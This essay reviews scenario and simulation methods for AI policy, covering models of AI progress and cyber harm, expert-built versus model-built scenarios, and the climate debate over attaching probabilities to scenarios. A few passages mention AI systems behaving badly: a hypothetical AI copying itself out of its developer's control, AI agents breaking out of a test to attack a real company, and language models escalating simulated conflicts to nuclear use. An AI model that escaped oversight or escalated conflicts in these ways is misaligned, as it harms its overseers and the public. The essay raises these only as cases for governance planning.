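Measuring harm requires a different kind of model. In December 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and language models playing the role of experts estimated these quantities from AI's scores on hacking benchmarks. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates.

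This is closer to what a regulator needs, because a safeguard can change one of the numbers. If a rule halved the number of attackers who could get help from AI, and nothing else changed, it would halve the additional damage. But attackers might switch to an open-weight model or choose an easier kind of attack, and somebody has to estimate that too.

Multiplying uncertain numbers also produces very wide ranges. Suppose a simulation multiplies four factors, and the experts' estimate of each could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If their errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the product might be anywhere from a ninth of the central estimate to nine times it. But if the experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about every factor, the errors compound and the range runs from 1/81 of the central estimate to 81 times it. Running the simulation a million times instead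 of a thousand would estimate either range more precisely but would not narrow it.

The four approaches compare as follows:

| Model | Main inputs | Feedback | Main outputs | Policies that users could test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Compute needed for full automation, returns to research, investment | AI speeds up research into AI | Years from 20% to 100% automation | Crude limits on spending |
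| *GATE* | Returns to research, investment costs, compute needed for automation | Automation increases income, which pays for more AI | Growth, consumption, share of tasks automated | Taxes, subsidies and labour rules, with an extension |
| AI Futures Project | Task lengths, computing power, research effort | AI speeds up coding, then research | Date of automated coding and speed of later progress | Slower growth in computing power |
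| SaferAI | Benchmark scores and expert estimates | None from harm back to AI development | Damage from several kinds of cyberattack | Safeguards that affect one step of an attack |

### Has anyone tested an AI rule this way?

Nobody appears to have published a full robust decision making study of a frontier AI rule. Supporters have been proposing one since at least 2023, but have so far only outlined simulations in which companies, users and regulators each follow their own rules of behaviour.

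Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and barely cover how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would work together if prevention failed. One of his examples is an AI system that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself. It is unclear how dangerous this would be, and existing policies contain no agreed response. He recommends robust decision making because these organisations may never agree on the probability of such an event, but could still tell one another how they would respond.

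Mengesha mainly proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" and doesn't run a simulation. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan for them in advance. The plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Officials could check the plans for gaps, such as two companies each relying on the other to warn the government. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with advantages such as access to public computing power, and making organisations put up a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

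The registry could also supply some of what the simulations lack. Modellers now have to guess what a developer would do after a dangerous test result. With the registry, they could start from the developer's own plan. The developer might not follow it, so modellers should also simulate futures in which the developer carries out the plan late or turns out to have been bluffing.

A simple model of AI progress would be enough for a first study. An analyst could add a reporting delay and a regulator that can handle a limited number of tests, then examine when a new rule would take effect too late. This wouldn't estimate the size of the harm, but a ministry could still compare several rules by how often they take effect in time. If every ministry and think tank used the same model, though, they would all overlook the same dangers.

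Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. Most simulations of AI progress have the same limitation because they vary only the future, not the actions taken. Even a small study that varied both would make the results more useful to officials.

### Expert judgement inside the model

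The most serious objection is that a simulation of AI progress may be expert opinion in a more impressive form. Experts choose the equations, the parameter ranges and the definition of failure. River models also contain judgements, but engineers can check them against a century of measurements, while no measurements exist of what happens when AI does all the research into AI.

According to the research group Convergence Analysis, Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertainties with 47 possible values between them, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They then surveyed experts about each uncertainty and used a computer to find four scenarios that best captured clusters in the answers. Although the scenarios were computed, Convergence Analysis says they are only as good for prediction as the experts' forecasts.

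The objection is right about dates and probabilities, but it is weaker against the other uses of a model. An expert can write "progress will accelerate" without giving a clear reason, but to write an equation they have to say how large λ is and whether chips are a bottleneck. Others can then change one assumption and see what happens. The critique of the AI 2027 model was possible because the model's creators had published their assumptions and code. It would have been much harder to show that an expert's intuition barely depended on the present state of AI.

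Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically replicated Davidson's model or tried to break it, even though models of this kind influence policy and investment. They call for independent teams to test the main assumptions, publish how much the results depend on each input, and keep comparing predictions with events. The teams should be separate from the organisations whose futures they are predicting, and should be spread across several places, including universities, governments and civil society, so that the work doesn't end when one funder loses interest.

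The inputs to a simulation need checking as much as its code. Modellers often want to know how much AI already speeds up research, but researchers' own impressions, which are the easiest evidence to collect, can be wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A modeller who relied on their impressions would have entered a speed-up into the feedback loop when the trial measured a slowdown. The tools have improved a great deal since the trial.

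Independent teams can test the early parts of a model fairly soon by comparing its predictions for spending, software efficiency or task lengths with what happens. The acceleration is harder to test because the two versions of the software equation, with and without the chip bottleneck, could fit the same history and make different predictions only for the period once AI does most of the research. By then a government may have little time to choose between them. Until someone finds a better test, a rule should have to work under both versions.

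### Language models as actors

Since the missing part is mostly human behaviour, some researchers use language models to simulate it. They tell one model to act as a head of government and another as a rival, then let them respond to each other for several rounds. This is much cheaper than assembling officials for a game, and the researchers can repeat it hundreds of times with small changes.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play simulated nations. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These results are a good reason not to let those models run foreign policy, but they are poor evidence about what real governments would do, since the behaviour might come from the models' training or the wording of their instructions.

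An obvious way to check a simulation that uses language models is to give people the same crisis. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues did this with 214 national security experts and an imaginary confrontation between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but differed significantly in individual actions and could be more aggressive. These differences matter when testing a policy, because a rule may fail on a single action, such as a government deciding not to share a warning. Researchers would also have to repeat the comparison for newer models, which may behave differently.

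RAND's games offer a more relevant comparison for AI policy. Researchers could give language models the briefing from Robot Insurgency and see whether their advice depends on whom they blame for the attack, as it did for the human players. The researchers would need to use games that RAND hasn't published, since a language model may have been trained on the published reports and repeat what the players said. Most of the Robot Insurgency players were analysts, so a language model that matched them perfectly would be imitating analysts in a two-hour exercise. Neither the game nor the simulation tests whether a president would act the same way during a real attack.

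## How the two kinds of scenario set compare in use

Researchers have rarely compared expert-built and model-built scenarios directly to see which lead to better decisions. The clearest comparison comes from a water agency.

### One water plan, two sets of scenarios

RAND researchers built both kinds of scenario set for the 2005 water plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in southern California. They presented them in workshops to the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community members. The agency supplied 800,000 people in the 2000s and thought it might have to supply 300,000 more by 2025. Its plan called for 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water, but did not account for climate change. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the workshops, and *Long-Term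 Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) summarises the results.

The four expert-built scenarios combined two climates, one slightly warmer and wetter and the other hotter and drier, with the agency either meeting or missing its goals. In the wetter climate the agency never ran short of water. In the drier one it ran short in 19% of years if it met its goals and 42% if it missed them, so the obvious lesson was to meet the goals.

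For the model-built set, the team ran a simulation of the agency's water supply 200 times. In 120 of the runs the plan failed, meaning that its total cost exceeded $3.75 billion. Three conditions accounted for 70% of these failures: a drier climate, less rain soaking into the ground, and a recycling programme that missed its target. The grid included the climate but had no axis for how much rain reached the groundwater. It also treated the agency's goals as a single factor, but in the simulation missing the recycling goal mattered more than missing the goal for refilling the groundwater. A manager who could fund only one of the two programmes would therefore learn more from the simulation than from the grid.

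Participants rated both sets:

| Statement | Expert-built set | Model-built set |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision-makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

Lempert concludes that the model-built scenarios were more useful but harder to understand. The ratings support the claim about difficulty better than the claim about usefulness. The model-built set did better on one statement about usefulness but only tied on the other, which was about finding ways to improve a plan, the main purpose of scenario discovery. The raters were also working with the researchers who had developed the method.

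The agency's next decision is better evidence. When the analysts let the simulated agency update its plan every few years, the number of failures fell from 120 to 30. The agency then decided to invest more in water efficiency early on, monitor the results and adapt later. Nobody knows what it would have decided with only the grid, but the grid could not have shown how much updating the plan would reduce failures.

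*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar trade-off from interviews with experts about both kinds of scenario. The experts found scenarios chosen by qualitative methods easier to understand and most useful for scoping, or working out what the problem includes. They thought scenarios chosen by quantitative methods contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and choosing between options. Lempert was one of the paper's four authors, so this isn't fully independent confirmation of the workshop results.

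The same paper reports two experiments on how to present scenarios from a simulation. If the analyst "rotates" the uncertainties before running PRIM, one condition can combine several uncertainties, which often describes the failures more accurately and with fewer conditions. Users preferred the rotated versions, but mainly when the combined uncertainties were conceptually similar. An official might accept a condition on the combined cost of chips and electricity but be baffled by one that mixed chip costs with public trust in AI. Ter Horst and colleagues rejected slanted rules as too hard to understand without asking any users, and these experiments suggest that users would find some of those rules acceptable. The abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect, so the preference could be slight. The experiments also measured what people liked, and the rotated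 versions may not have helped them make better decisions.

### How scenarios change experts' minds

The evidence on expert-built scenarios alone is more detailed. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports three field experiments at American transport agencies that were deciding which roads, railways and ports to invest in for the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners, and they knew the agencies would use their advice.

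A few days before a workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of organisation. Each group spent the morning discussing its scenario and voting on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon, everyone saw all the scenarios and compared the votes. The experts answered the original questions again at the end of the day and, in two of the workshops, also after the morning session.

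Experts who worked with scenarios changed many of their judgements, but their overall confidence barely changed. At a state transport department, 55% of 343 judgements had changed by the end of the day, yet the number experts called "highly certain" went from 158 to 157. At an ocean port, 70% of 285 judgements changed, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. Earlier experiments with students had produced conflicting results on whether scenarios raise or lower confidence. The results from these experts do not fit the common claim that scenarios cure overconfidence.

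The morning session had a clearer effect. When port experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. For investments that the group had found wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had started out completely certain changed only 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% across all levels of confidence.

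In the third experiment, 27 experts at a federal agency chose investment strategies for 13 types of infrastructure, making 351 recommendations in all. The share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy, building specific projects, fell from 65% to 50% after the experts had seen all the scenarios, while the share for a more flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%. If officials react to AI scenarios in the same way, they may become more willing to pass a law whose duties begin only when a trigger is met. That would be welcome if the trigger works, but the experiment measured only the experts' preferences, not whether flexible plans turned out better.

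None of the experiments had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some answers would probably have changed anyway, since people who answer a detailed question twice in one week are often inconsistent. The port used a seven-point confidence scale and the state department a four-point one, which may partly explain why more judgements changed at the port. Inconsistency would not explain why the changes followed the scenarios, but the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful. Someone who turned against a railway for an unrelated reason could have voted against it and then rated it lower in the questionnaire. The 351 recommendations are also less informative than 351 independent ones would be, because each expert made 13 of them.

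### Comparing old scenarios with what happened

Another way to judge a set of scenarios is to check later whether the actual future fell inside it. This test is fair for a set, because one that leaves out the future that arrives provides no warning of it, even though scenarios are not predictions. Pielke's *Hits and Misses*, an article about the record of the International Energy Agency's scenarios, quotes Herman Kahn as calling a scenario "a more or less imaginative sequence of events".

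The test has to be about combinations of factors, though, because a set can easily pass on each factor separately if its scenarios are extreme enough. GO-Science's 2026 set includes capability scores of 1 and 5, the two ends of its scale, so almost any level of AI capability in 2030 will fall between them. The combination of capability with security, adoption and the other factors could still be unlike any of the five scenarios. Even if each of five independent factors has an 80% chance of ending up inside its range, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

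In 2016, the energy researcher Evelina Trutnevyte tested a model retrospectively by simulating Britain's electricity system from 1990 to 2014 and comparing the cheapest path with the one the country actually took. The real path cost between 9% and 23% more, depending on the assumptions. Energy planners often use the cheapest path as their scenario, and in this case it would have misled them. She recommended that they also explore large numbers of slightly more expensive paths, which are more likely to include the real one. This is a good argument for running a model many times, but the study didn't compare the results with expert-built scenarios.

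Experts don't have a good record with surprises either. In 1999, a US commission reviewed 20 sets of scenarios about threats to the country, all of which tended to extrapolate existing concerns, though the commission itself had warned that terrorists could strike on the scale of 9/11. This example comes from the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), which reviewed 52 publications on how well scenarios work and found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits often claimed for them. It found no study that had gone back to check whether organisations that used scenarios had more robust strategies. It did find one study linking scenario use to higher profits, among British water and IT consulting firms, but as Phadnis and colleagues point out, successful firms may simply be more likely to use scenarios.

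The review's main text draws on work by Lempert and others at RAND, who had a strong incentive to report any good results they found. This makes the review's pessimistic conclusion more credible. However, the review is 17 years old, and later studies, such as those by Phadnis and Parker, have filled only some of the gaps.

### The comparison by criterion

The evidence is much better for some differences between the two kinds than for others:

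| Criterion | Expert-built set | Model-built set | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of combinations | A handful | Hundreds or thousands, but only of factors in the model | Calculation |
| Traceability | Depends on how well the team records its choices | Anyone with the code and data can repeat the runs | Mostly reasoning, with one case on each side |
| Speed of revision | Quick to add a new idea | Quick to change a number, slow to add a new mechanism | Reasoning |
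| Ease of understanding | Better | Worse | Workshop ratings and interviews |
| Openness to surprise | Can include any event that someone imagines | Can reveal unexpected combinations of known factors | Reviews of older studies, and reasoning |
| Exposure to steering | Through the choice and wording of scenarios | Through the ranges, equations and definition of failure | Field experiments for expert-built sets, otherwise reasoning |

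GO-Science's five scenarios contain only 75 of the 375 possible pairings of scores. If a computer instead picked 200 combinations at random from the same six uncertainties, the sample would probably include all 375 pairings, each about eight times on average. It would also include about 80% of the possible groups of three scores. But it would contain at most 1.3% of the 15,625 complete combinations, so it could easily miss a failure that requires four or five exact conditions.

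Officials read only the one or two scenarios that the analyst extracts from 200 runs, and *Reinvigorating the Scenario Technique to Expand Uncertainty Consideration* warns that when a study has only a handful of scenarios, both its developers and its users capture only a subset of the uncertainties. A model-built scenario has the advantage that the analyst can say what share of the failures it covers, whereas nobody can calculate what an expert-built set is missing.

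Traceability matters most when people disagree about a policy. In 2007, RAND analysts used scenario discovery to find the conditions under which a bill to renew the US government's terrorism insurance programme would fail to save taxpayers money. A supporter of the bill used the results in the Senate. Opponents called the analysis "insidious" but did not dispute the scenarios. By contrast, the European Environment Agency describes a Dutch planning project in which participants interpreted the axes of their grid in three contradictory ways. They never agreed on one interpretation, and the project published several reports that treated the axes differently. Two cases can't settle which kind of scenario set is easier to trace, and a badly documented simulation would be harder to follow than a well-documented workshop.

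Which kind of set is faster to update depends on what has changed. When a new estimate of algorithmic progress comes out, an analyst can change one number in a model and have new results the same day, whereas GO-Science took almost three years to replace its 2023 expert-built set. But when something new happens, such as AI agents breaking out of a test and attacking a real company, an expert can write a scenario about it within days, while a modeller first has to work out how to represent it.

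A survey of 22 scenario studies, included in a review by the European Environment Agency, found no surprises in the model-based ones. That finding may not apply to newer simulations, because the studies were all published by 2005, before scenario discovery was common. A study can also count as model-based simply because someone used a model to put numbers on an expert's story. Methods based on axes can miss surprises too, because planners tend to remove strange combinations as inconsistent, as CFG did when it ruled out an arms race before automated research. A simulation keeps odd combinations of the factors it includes unless an analyst excludes them.

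Phadnis and colleagues' morning sessions suggest that a single scenario can shift expert opinion towards whatever suits that scenario, so people could use one to steer a decision. A minister who wanted support for a licensing law could commission a vivid account of a rogue AI, and an AI company that opposed the law could commission one about AI progress levelling off. Showing people several scenarios should make steering harder, but whoever chooses the scenarios could still favour one side. With a simulation, an analyst could steer less obviously, for example by widening the range of an input until a policy starts to fail. Most officials would not notice, but if the analysts have published the model, officials could hire someone to check it.

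Vividness can sway people's judgment when scenarios come with numbers, too. After the last workshop at the California water agency, 40% of participants thought bad climate outcomes for the agency were more likely than they had believed before. They may have learned something real, since the simulation used results from 21 climate models. But they had also spent a day looking at futures in which their plan failed, and some may have mistaken the share of runs in which it failed for the probability that it would fail.

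### Combining the two

It usually makes sense to use both experts and computer models, because experts are better at imagining new dangers and models are better at working through combinations. In a hybrid design, experts name the uncertainties, a model searches the combinations for failures, and experts write up the failures as scenarios. The water agency's model-built set followed this design. The goals and uncertain factors came from workshops with local people, the agency's planners and members of the community estimated how likely the agency was to meet its goals, and the team gave the main group of failures a memorable name, "Dry, Flashy, Low-Recycling".

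The first step is easy to do badly. People in a group discussion often come up with fewer ideas than the same people would have produced alone, because they aren't thinking of their own ideas while they discuss someone else's. The RAND psychologist Andrew Parker, whose 2023 talk appears in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023), suggests that participants write down ideas individually and then discuss the combined list. He also recommends mixed groups. For an AI rule, that would mean including people who have run a regulator or written up fraud investigations, as well as people who build models.

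The last step, turning the model's results into a story, can mislead readers about what those results depend on. Suppose voluntary reporting fails in the simulation when progress is fast and reports are late. The writer will need a country, a company and a reason for the delay, and may add a race with China to make the story exciting. Readers could then conclude that the policy is safe as long as there is no race. The writer should list the conditions that came from the model separately, so that readers can see which details were added for the story.

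A hybrid can also include surprises that a person has to suggest. When RAND analysts advised the Israeli government on natural gas in 2009, they tested what would happen if Egypt stopped supplying gas. The interruption didn't change which strategies performed best, but the test was well worth doing because Egypt's supplies to Israel did stop after the Arab Spring.

A ministry without a usable simulation could try the method in Ram (2012), *Extending the combined use of Scenarios and Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a doctoral thesis. Ram generates a larger and more systematic set of extreme scenarios than planners normally use, and describes each one in a short snapshot instead of a full story. Decision-makers then score how well each option meets each of their objectives in every scenario, and compare the options by regret, converted into an equivalent cost. She tried this on three real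 decisions, about infrastructure priorities, agricultural commodities and the sale of a port, and also ran an experiment and a simulation. The method's main benefits appeared to be that it made questioning decision-makers more efficient and their choices more robust. She assessed it only with single decision-makers, so it remains untested in a ministry where several people have to agree.

This approach is attractive for AI because it uses people's judgements in place of the missing equations. However, three policies, four objectives and 12 scenarios would require 144 scores, and an official who doesn't know how a licensing law would perform in a take-off scenario can only guess. Colleagues could at least compare their scores to see where their guesses differ.

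Another hybrid makes a scenario set easier to keep up to date. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint project of RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, links scenarios to specific questions for forecasters to answer. Planners re-examine any important assumption that an answer contradicts, then brief policymakers on the revised scenarios in time for the normal planning cycle. The project includes an example about how AI will change now that companies sell agents as desktop products. This method could help with a set like GO-Science's, which otherwise goes out of date between editions without anyone judging that it has.

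### From water and roads to AI

The findings about people are the most likely to carry over to AI policy, because there is no obvious reason why a scenario would influence a transport executive but not an AI official. Prior certainty may matter even more in AI policy, where many participants have argued publicly for years that catastrophe is close or that it is science fiction. If they resemble the most certain transport experts, one day with a scenario will change relatively few of their minds. It may change more minds among officials who are new to the subject.

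The advantages of model-built scenarios are less likely to carry over to AI policy. The California participants were looking at a model of their own water system, which they knew well enough to tell whether the results were sensible. The agency also had one plan, a clear measure of failure and the authority to change course. A simulation of AI progress has no track record, and an official who distrusts its equations has no reason to value the trade-offs it shows. For now, the finding that simulations are hard to explain probably applies to AI more strongly than the finding that they are useful for planning.

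Climate policy may be a closer parallel to AI policy than local water supply is. Parson (2008), in *Useful global-change scenarios*, argues that scenarios of global change have had a weak and indirect connection to decisions because they have more users than scenarios in other fields, and those users need different things. The same is true of AI scenarios. A treasury, a health department and a safety institute may all use the same GO-Science document, and each will find some of its questions missing. A set built around one proposed rule would avoid this problem, whether experts or a computer chose the scenarios.

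A government could compare the two kinds of scenario set directly on AI policy by giving half of a group of officials an expert-built set and the other half a model-built one, asking both to review the same draft law, and counting how many in each half find a flaw already known to the organisers. If 50% would find it with one set and 70% with the other, the test would need about 93 officials in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Parker says researchers have studied these effects so little partly because senior decision-makers are scarce and their time is expensive. Junior officials or students could take their place in a realistic computer task. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants stood in for decision-makers in a simulated fishery, but it compared scenarios with forecasts, not the two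 kinds of scenario set with each other.

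## Should scenarios carry probabilities?

GO-Science, the OECD and CFG all published their AI scenarios without probabilities. An official who reads them learns what a take-off might look like, but not whether to give it a tenth of the planning budget or half. Climate researchers have argued about the same omission for 25 years and have seen some of its consequences.

### The climate dispute

In 2000, the UN's climate panel published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and highlighted six of them. In one of the six, the world emits about 30 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100, and in another, 5.2 billion. The writers had decided at the outset not to say how likely any scenario was, partly because they were adopting Shell's method, in which planners usually avoid probabilities.

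In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, the climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected that people who wanted to combat global warming first had to assess how likely it was. Two months later, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing the most likely one. Nakicenovic had led the team that wrote the scenarios.

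The team called its six main scenarios "equally sound" but said this did not mean they were equally likely. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, a government review of how people build and use such scenarios, describes this as a reasonable way to say that all six deserved serious attention. But many researchers needed probabilities for their own work, so they made them up. Some did this by counting scenarios, and others assumed that every level of emissions in the range was equally likely.

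### What happens when nobody states a number

Every choice between policies gives some futures more weight than others. In the invented loss table, a ministry compares voluntary reporting, immediate licensing and licensing on a trigger. Suppose a minister picks immediate licensing to minimise expected loss, the average loss weighted by probability. If she thinks slow and continued progress are equally likely, she must also think take-off is at least 54% likely. Others can check that belief against the evidence only if she states it.

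But the minister might give take-off a 20% chance and still choose immediate licensing, accepting a higher average loss to avoid the worst case. Since a choice doesn't always reveal a probability, there is a further reason to state one. A parliamentary committee would want to know whether a minister expects take-off or is simply cautious, because evidence that AI progress is slowing should change the first minister's mind but might not change the second's.

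Planners also judge likelihood when they build a set of scenarios, so even those who decline to give probabilities have already made some rough ones. GO-Science's team discarded 19 of its original 32 combinations as implausible or inconsistent. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program points out that any scenario people use for serious planning must be likely enough to justify the effort of studying it.

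If planners don't state how likely they think each scenario is, readers will make their own estimates, and counting scenarios is a bad way to do it. Two of the five scenarios in GO-Science's 2023 set had the highest capability score, so a reader who counted would give that level of AI a 40% chance. The same method would give 20% for the 2026 set, because GO-Science had merged the two, 33% for the health department's version, which kept only three scenarios, and 25% for the OECD's set of four. None of these differences reflects a change in anyone's view of how fast AI will progress.

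Given a high, a middle and a low scenario, readers tend to take the middle one as the forecast, so many climate modellers follow an informal rule of providing an even number. GO-Science's five scenarios fall into three rates of progress, which is the arrangement the rule is meant to avoid. Readers can also think an extreme scenario is more likely than it is, because they assume planners included it for being likely. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program gives the example of a melting ice sheet that raises the sea by five metres this century instead of half a metre. A coastal planner might well need that scenario, but whoever provides it has to keep repeating that it is unlikely.

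The climate panel's team warned readers that "equally sound" did not mean "equally likely", but some readers treated the scenarios as equally likely anyway. This weakens one possible defence of scenarios without numbers, that a clear warning is enough.

### What the number would describe

The probability that a detailed scenario will come true exactly as written is close to zero, because even if each detail is likely, all of them together are not. In GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, for example, AI systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. If this happened in 2030 instead, the scenario would strictly not have come true.

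However, people who ask for a scenario's probability are asking about futures like it, not the exact story. A scenario can stand for what the U.S. Climate Change Science Program calls a "thick slice" of futures, those that resemble it more than they resemble any other scenario in the set, and a slice can have a substantial probability.

But the size of each slice depends on the other scenarios. When the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) added Augmented Growth, some futures that had been closest to an older scenario became closest to the new one, so the older slice shrank although nothing in the world had changed. GO-Science also says that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future could move from one to another. Probabilities for the five scenarios would therefore not have to add up to 100%, and an official could not use them as weights.

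Forecasters can more easily give a probability to a condition with a clear boundary. For example, they could estimate the chance that AI agents will speed up AI research at least threefold by 2030, which is one of CFG's nine conditions. They could do the same for a model-built scenario, such as fast progress combined with late reporting, because its numerical limits already define a set of futures. Planners can leave the story without a probability and assign probabilities only to the few conditions that make a policy fail.

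Even a well-defined condition is hard to forecast if people can change it. Suppose experts give a disaster a 40% chance, the government responds, and the disaster doesn't happen. The experts' estimate may still have been right for the case where the government did nothing. Astronomers can avoid this problem by estimating the chance that an asteroid hits if nobody acts. One critic of AI risk estimates objected that AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of making a product people will buy.

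Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by giving a separate probability for each policy. They would estimate the chance of a disaster if the government introduced licensing, and the chance if it kept voluntary reporting, with ordinary commercial safety work included in both. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional questions. These questions are clearer, but the answers are harder to check because the government will try only one of the policies.

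### How an extreme pathway became "business as usual"

In 2011, climate modellers got four new emissions pathways, again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, would warm the world by nearly 5°C. According to Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*, the creators of RCP8.5 meant it as a "very high baseline emission scenario", never as a likely future. But many later research papers and news reports called it "business as usual", as if the world would follow it unless governments acted.

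A reader who mistook RCP8.5 for the default would have overestimated both the original danger and the progress made since. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) compare a new medium pathway with what might have happened without recent progress on policy and technology. Measured against RCP8.5, that progress has cut expected warming in 2100 by 1.7°C. They think the average of the scenarios without climate policy, about 3.5°C of warming, is a much easier baseline to justify, and measured against that the cut is about 0.7°C.

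Climate modellers have dropped the extreme pathway from their main set. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, judged that emissions as high as those in the pathway's successor, SSP5-8.5, had become implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, the introduction of climate policy and recent emissions. President Trump responded that the UN had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", so leaving out probabilities had not stopped people from treating the scenario as a failed forecast. Policy helped make the pathway implausible, which shows how people's choices can change what is being predicted.

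The new climate scenarios still have no probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have produced probabilistic emissions projections, but say these depend on judgements that the field does not widely share. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and that the highest be "as high as plausible". They do rank the scenarios roughly, in that they expect people to consider those at either end less likely than those in between.

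EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) argues that scenarios without probabilities are much less useful to policymakers, who need to know where to focus. Preventing the misreading of RCP8.5 did not require a full set of probabilities, though. Its users mainly needed to know that it was near the top of the range, and a label on every chart might have been enough. But a minister choosing how much to spend on flood defences needs to know how likely the scenarios are, as well as how they rank.

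Planners who knew the probability of an emissions pathway would still not know the probability of severe warming. In *Scenarios for CMIP7*, the IAMC, a consortium of the modellers who produce these scenarios, notes that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new high pathway, because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. AI planners should make the same distinction. A low chance of take-off doesn't mean a low chance of serious harm, because criminals could do a lot of damage with less capable systems.

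### Narayanan and Kapoor on AI extinction

The best-known argument against using probabilities in AI policy concerns human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody can justify a particular probability of extinction from AI well enough for a government to act on it.

They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but no past case resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. As titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, deaths caused by AI so far reflect only current technology. The second is to combine theory with observation, as astronomers do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often very large ones should occur. This works because asteroids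 are a purely physical system, while AI risk depends on inventions and governments.

Probabilities for these scenarios have to come from judgement, so the figure an official gets depends heavily on who is asked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave it at least 12%. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

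Officials may not be able to solve this by trusting the forecasters with the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary scoring can hardly detect someone who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, an organiser would need to score on the order of a hundred million forecasts with one standard rule, and a trillion with another, to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would come out ahead.

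These numbers are so large because the organiser gives the two forecasters different events, and only 1% of those events are rare enough for their answers to differ. If both forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand events would be enough with the first scoring rule. That test would be demanding but possible, but it would measure skill at predicting other rare events, such as bank failures or dam collapses, and nobody knows whether that skill carries over to predicting extinction.

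The argument is also political. A government that stops a company from releasing an open-weight model burdens people who may reject its reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think the government owes those people an explanation, and that a forecaster's guess of 10% doesn't count as one. They would accept forecasts of milestones, such as how AI affects employment, because forecasters can build a relevant record on those questions. On extinction, they recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

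Some replies don't address the actual objection. In the Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the host accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express strength of belief and needs no record of past cases. They accept that people can assign such probabilities to unique events, but argue that in this case the numbers are too unreliable to justify coercion.

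A reader of the essay made a better reply, which is that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about that. The reader would also test every policy against the possibility that the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has the burden of proof. Many people would agree, but this is a principle about who should have to justify themselves, and someone who thinks a government's first duty is to prevent disasters could put the burden on those who oppose restrictions.

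Hickman (2024), then a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities can be useful for policy even when events are rare or far off. One benefit is accountability, because others can use the numbers to track who consistently makes accurate predictions about AI progress. This argument is strong for the milestones that both sides want to forecast, but much weaker for extinction, because no one would survive to score a correct forecast.

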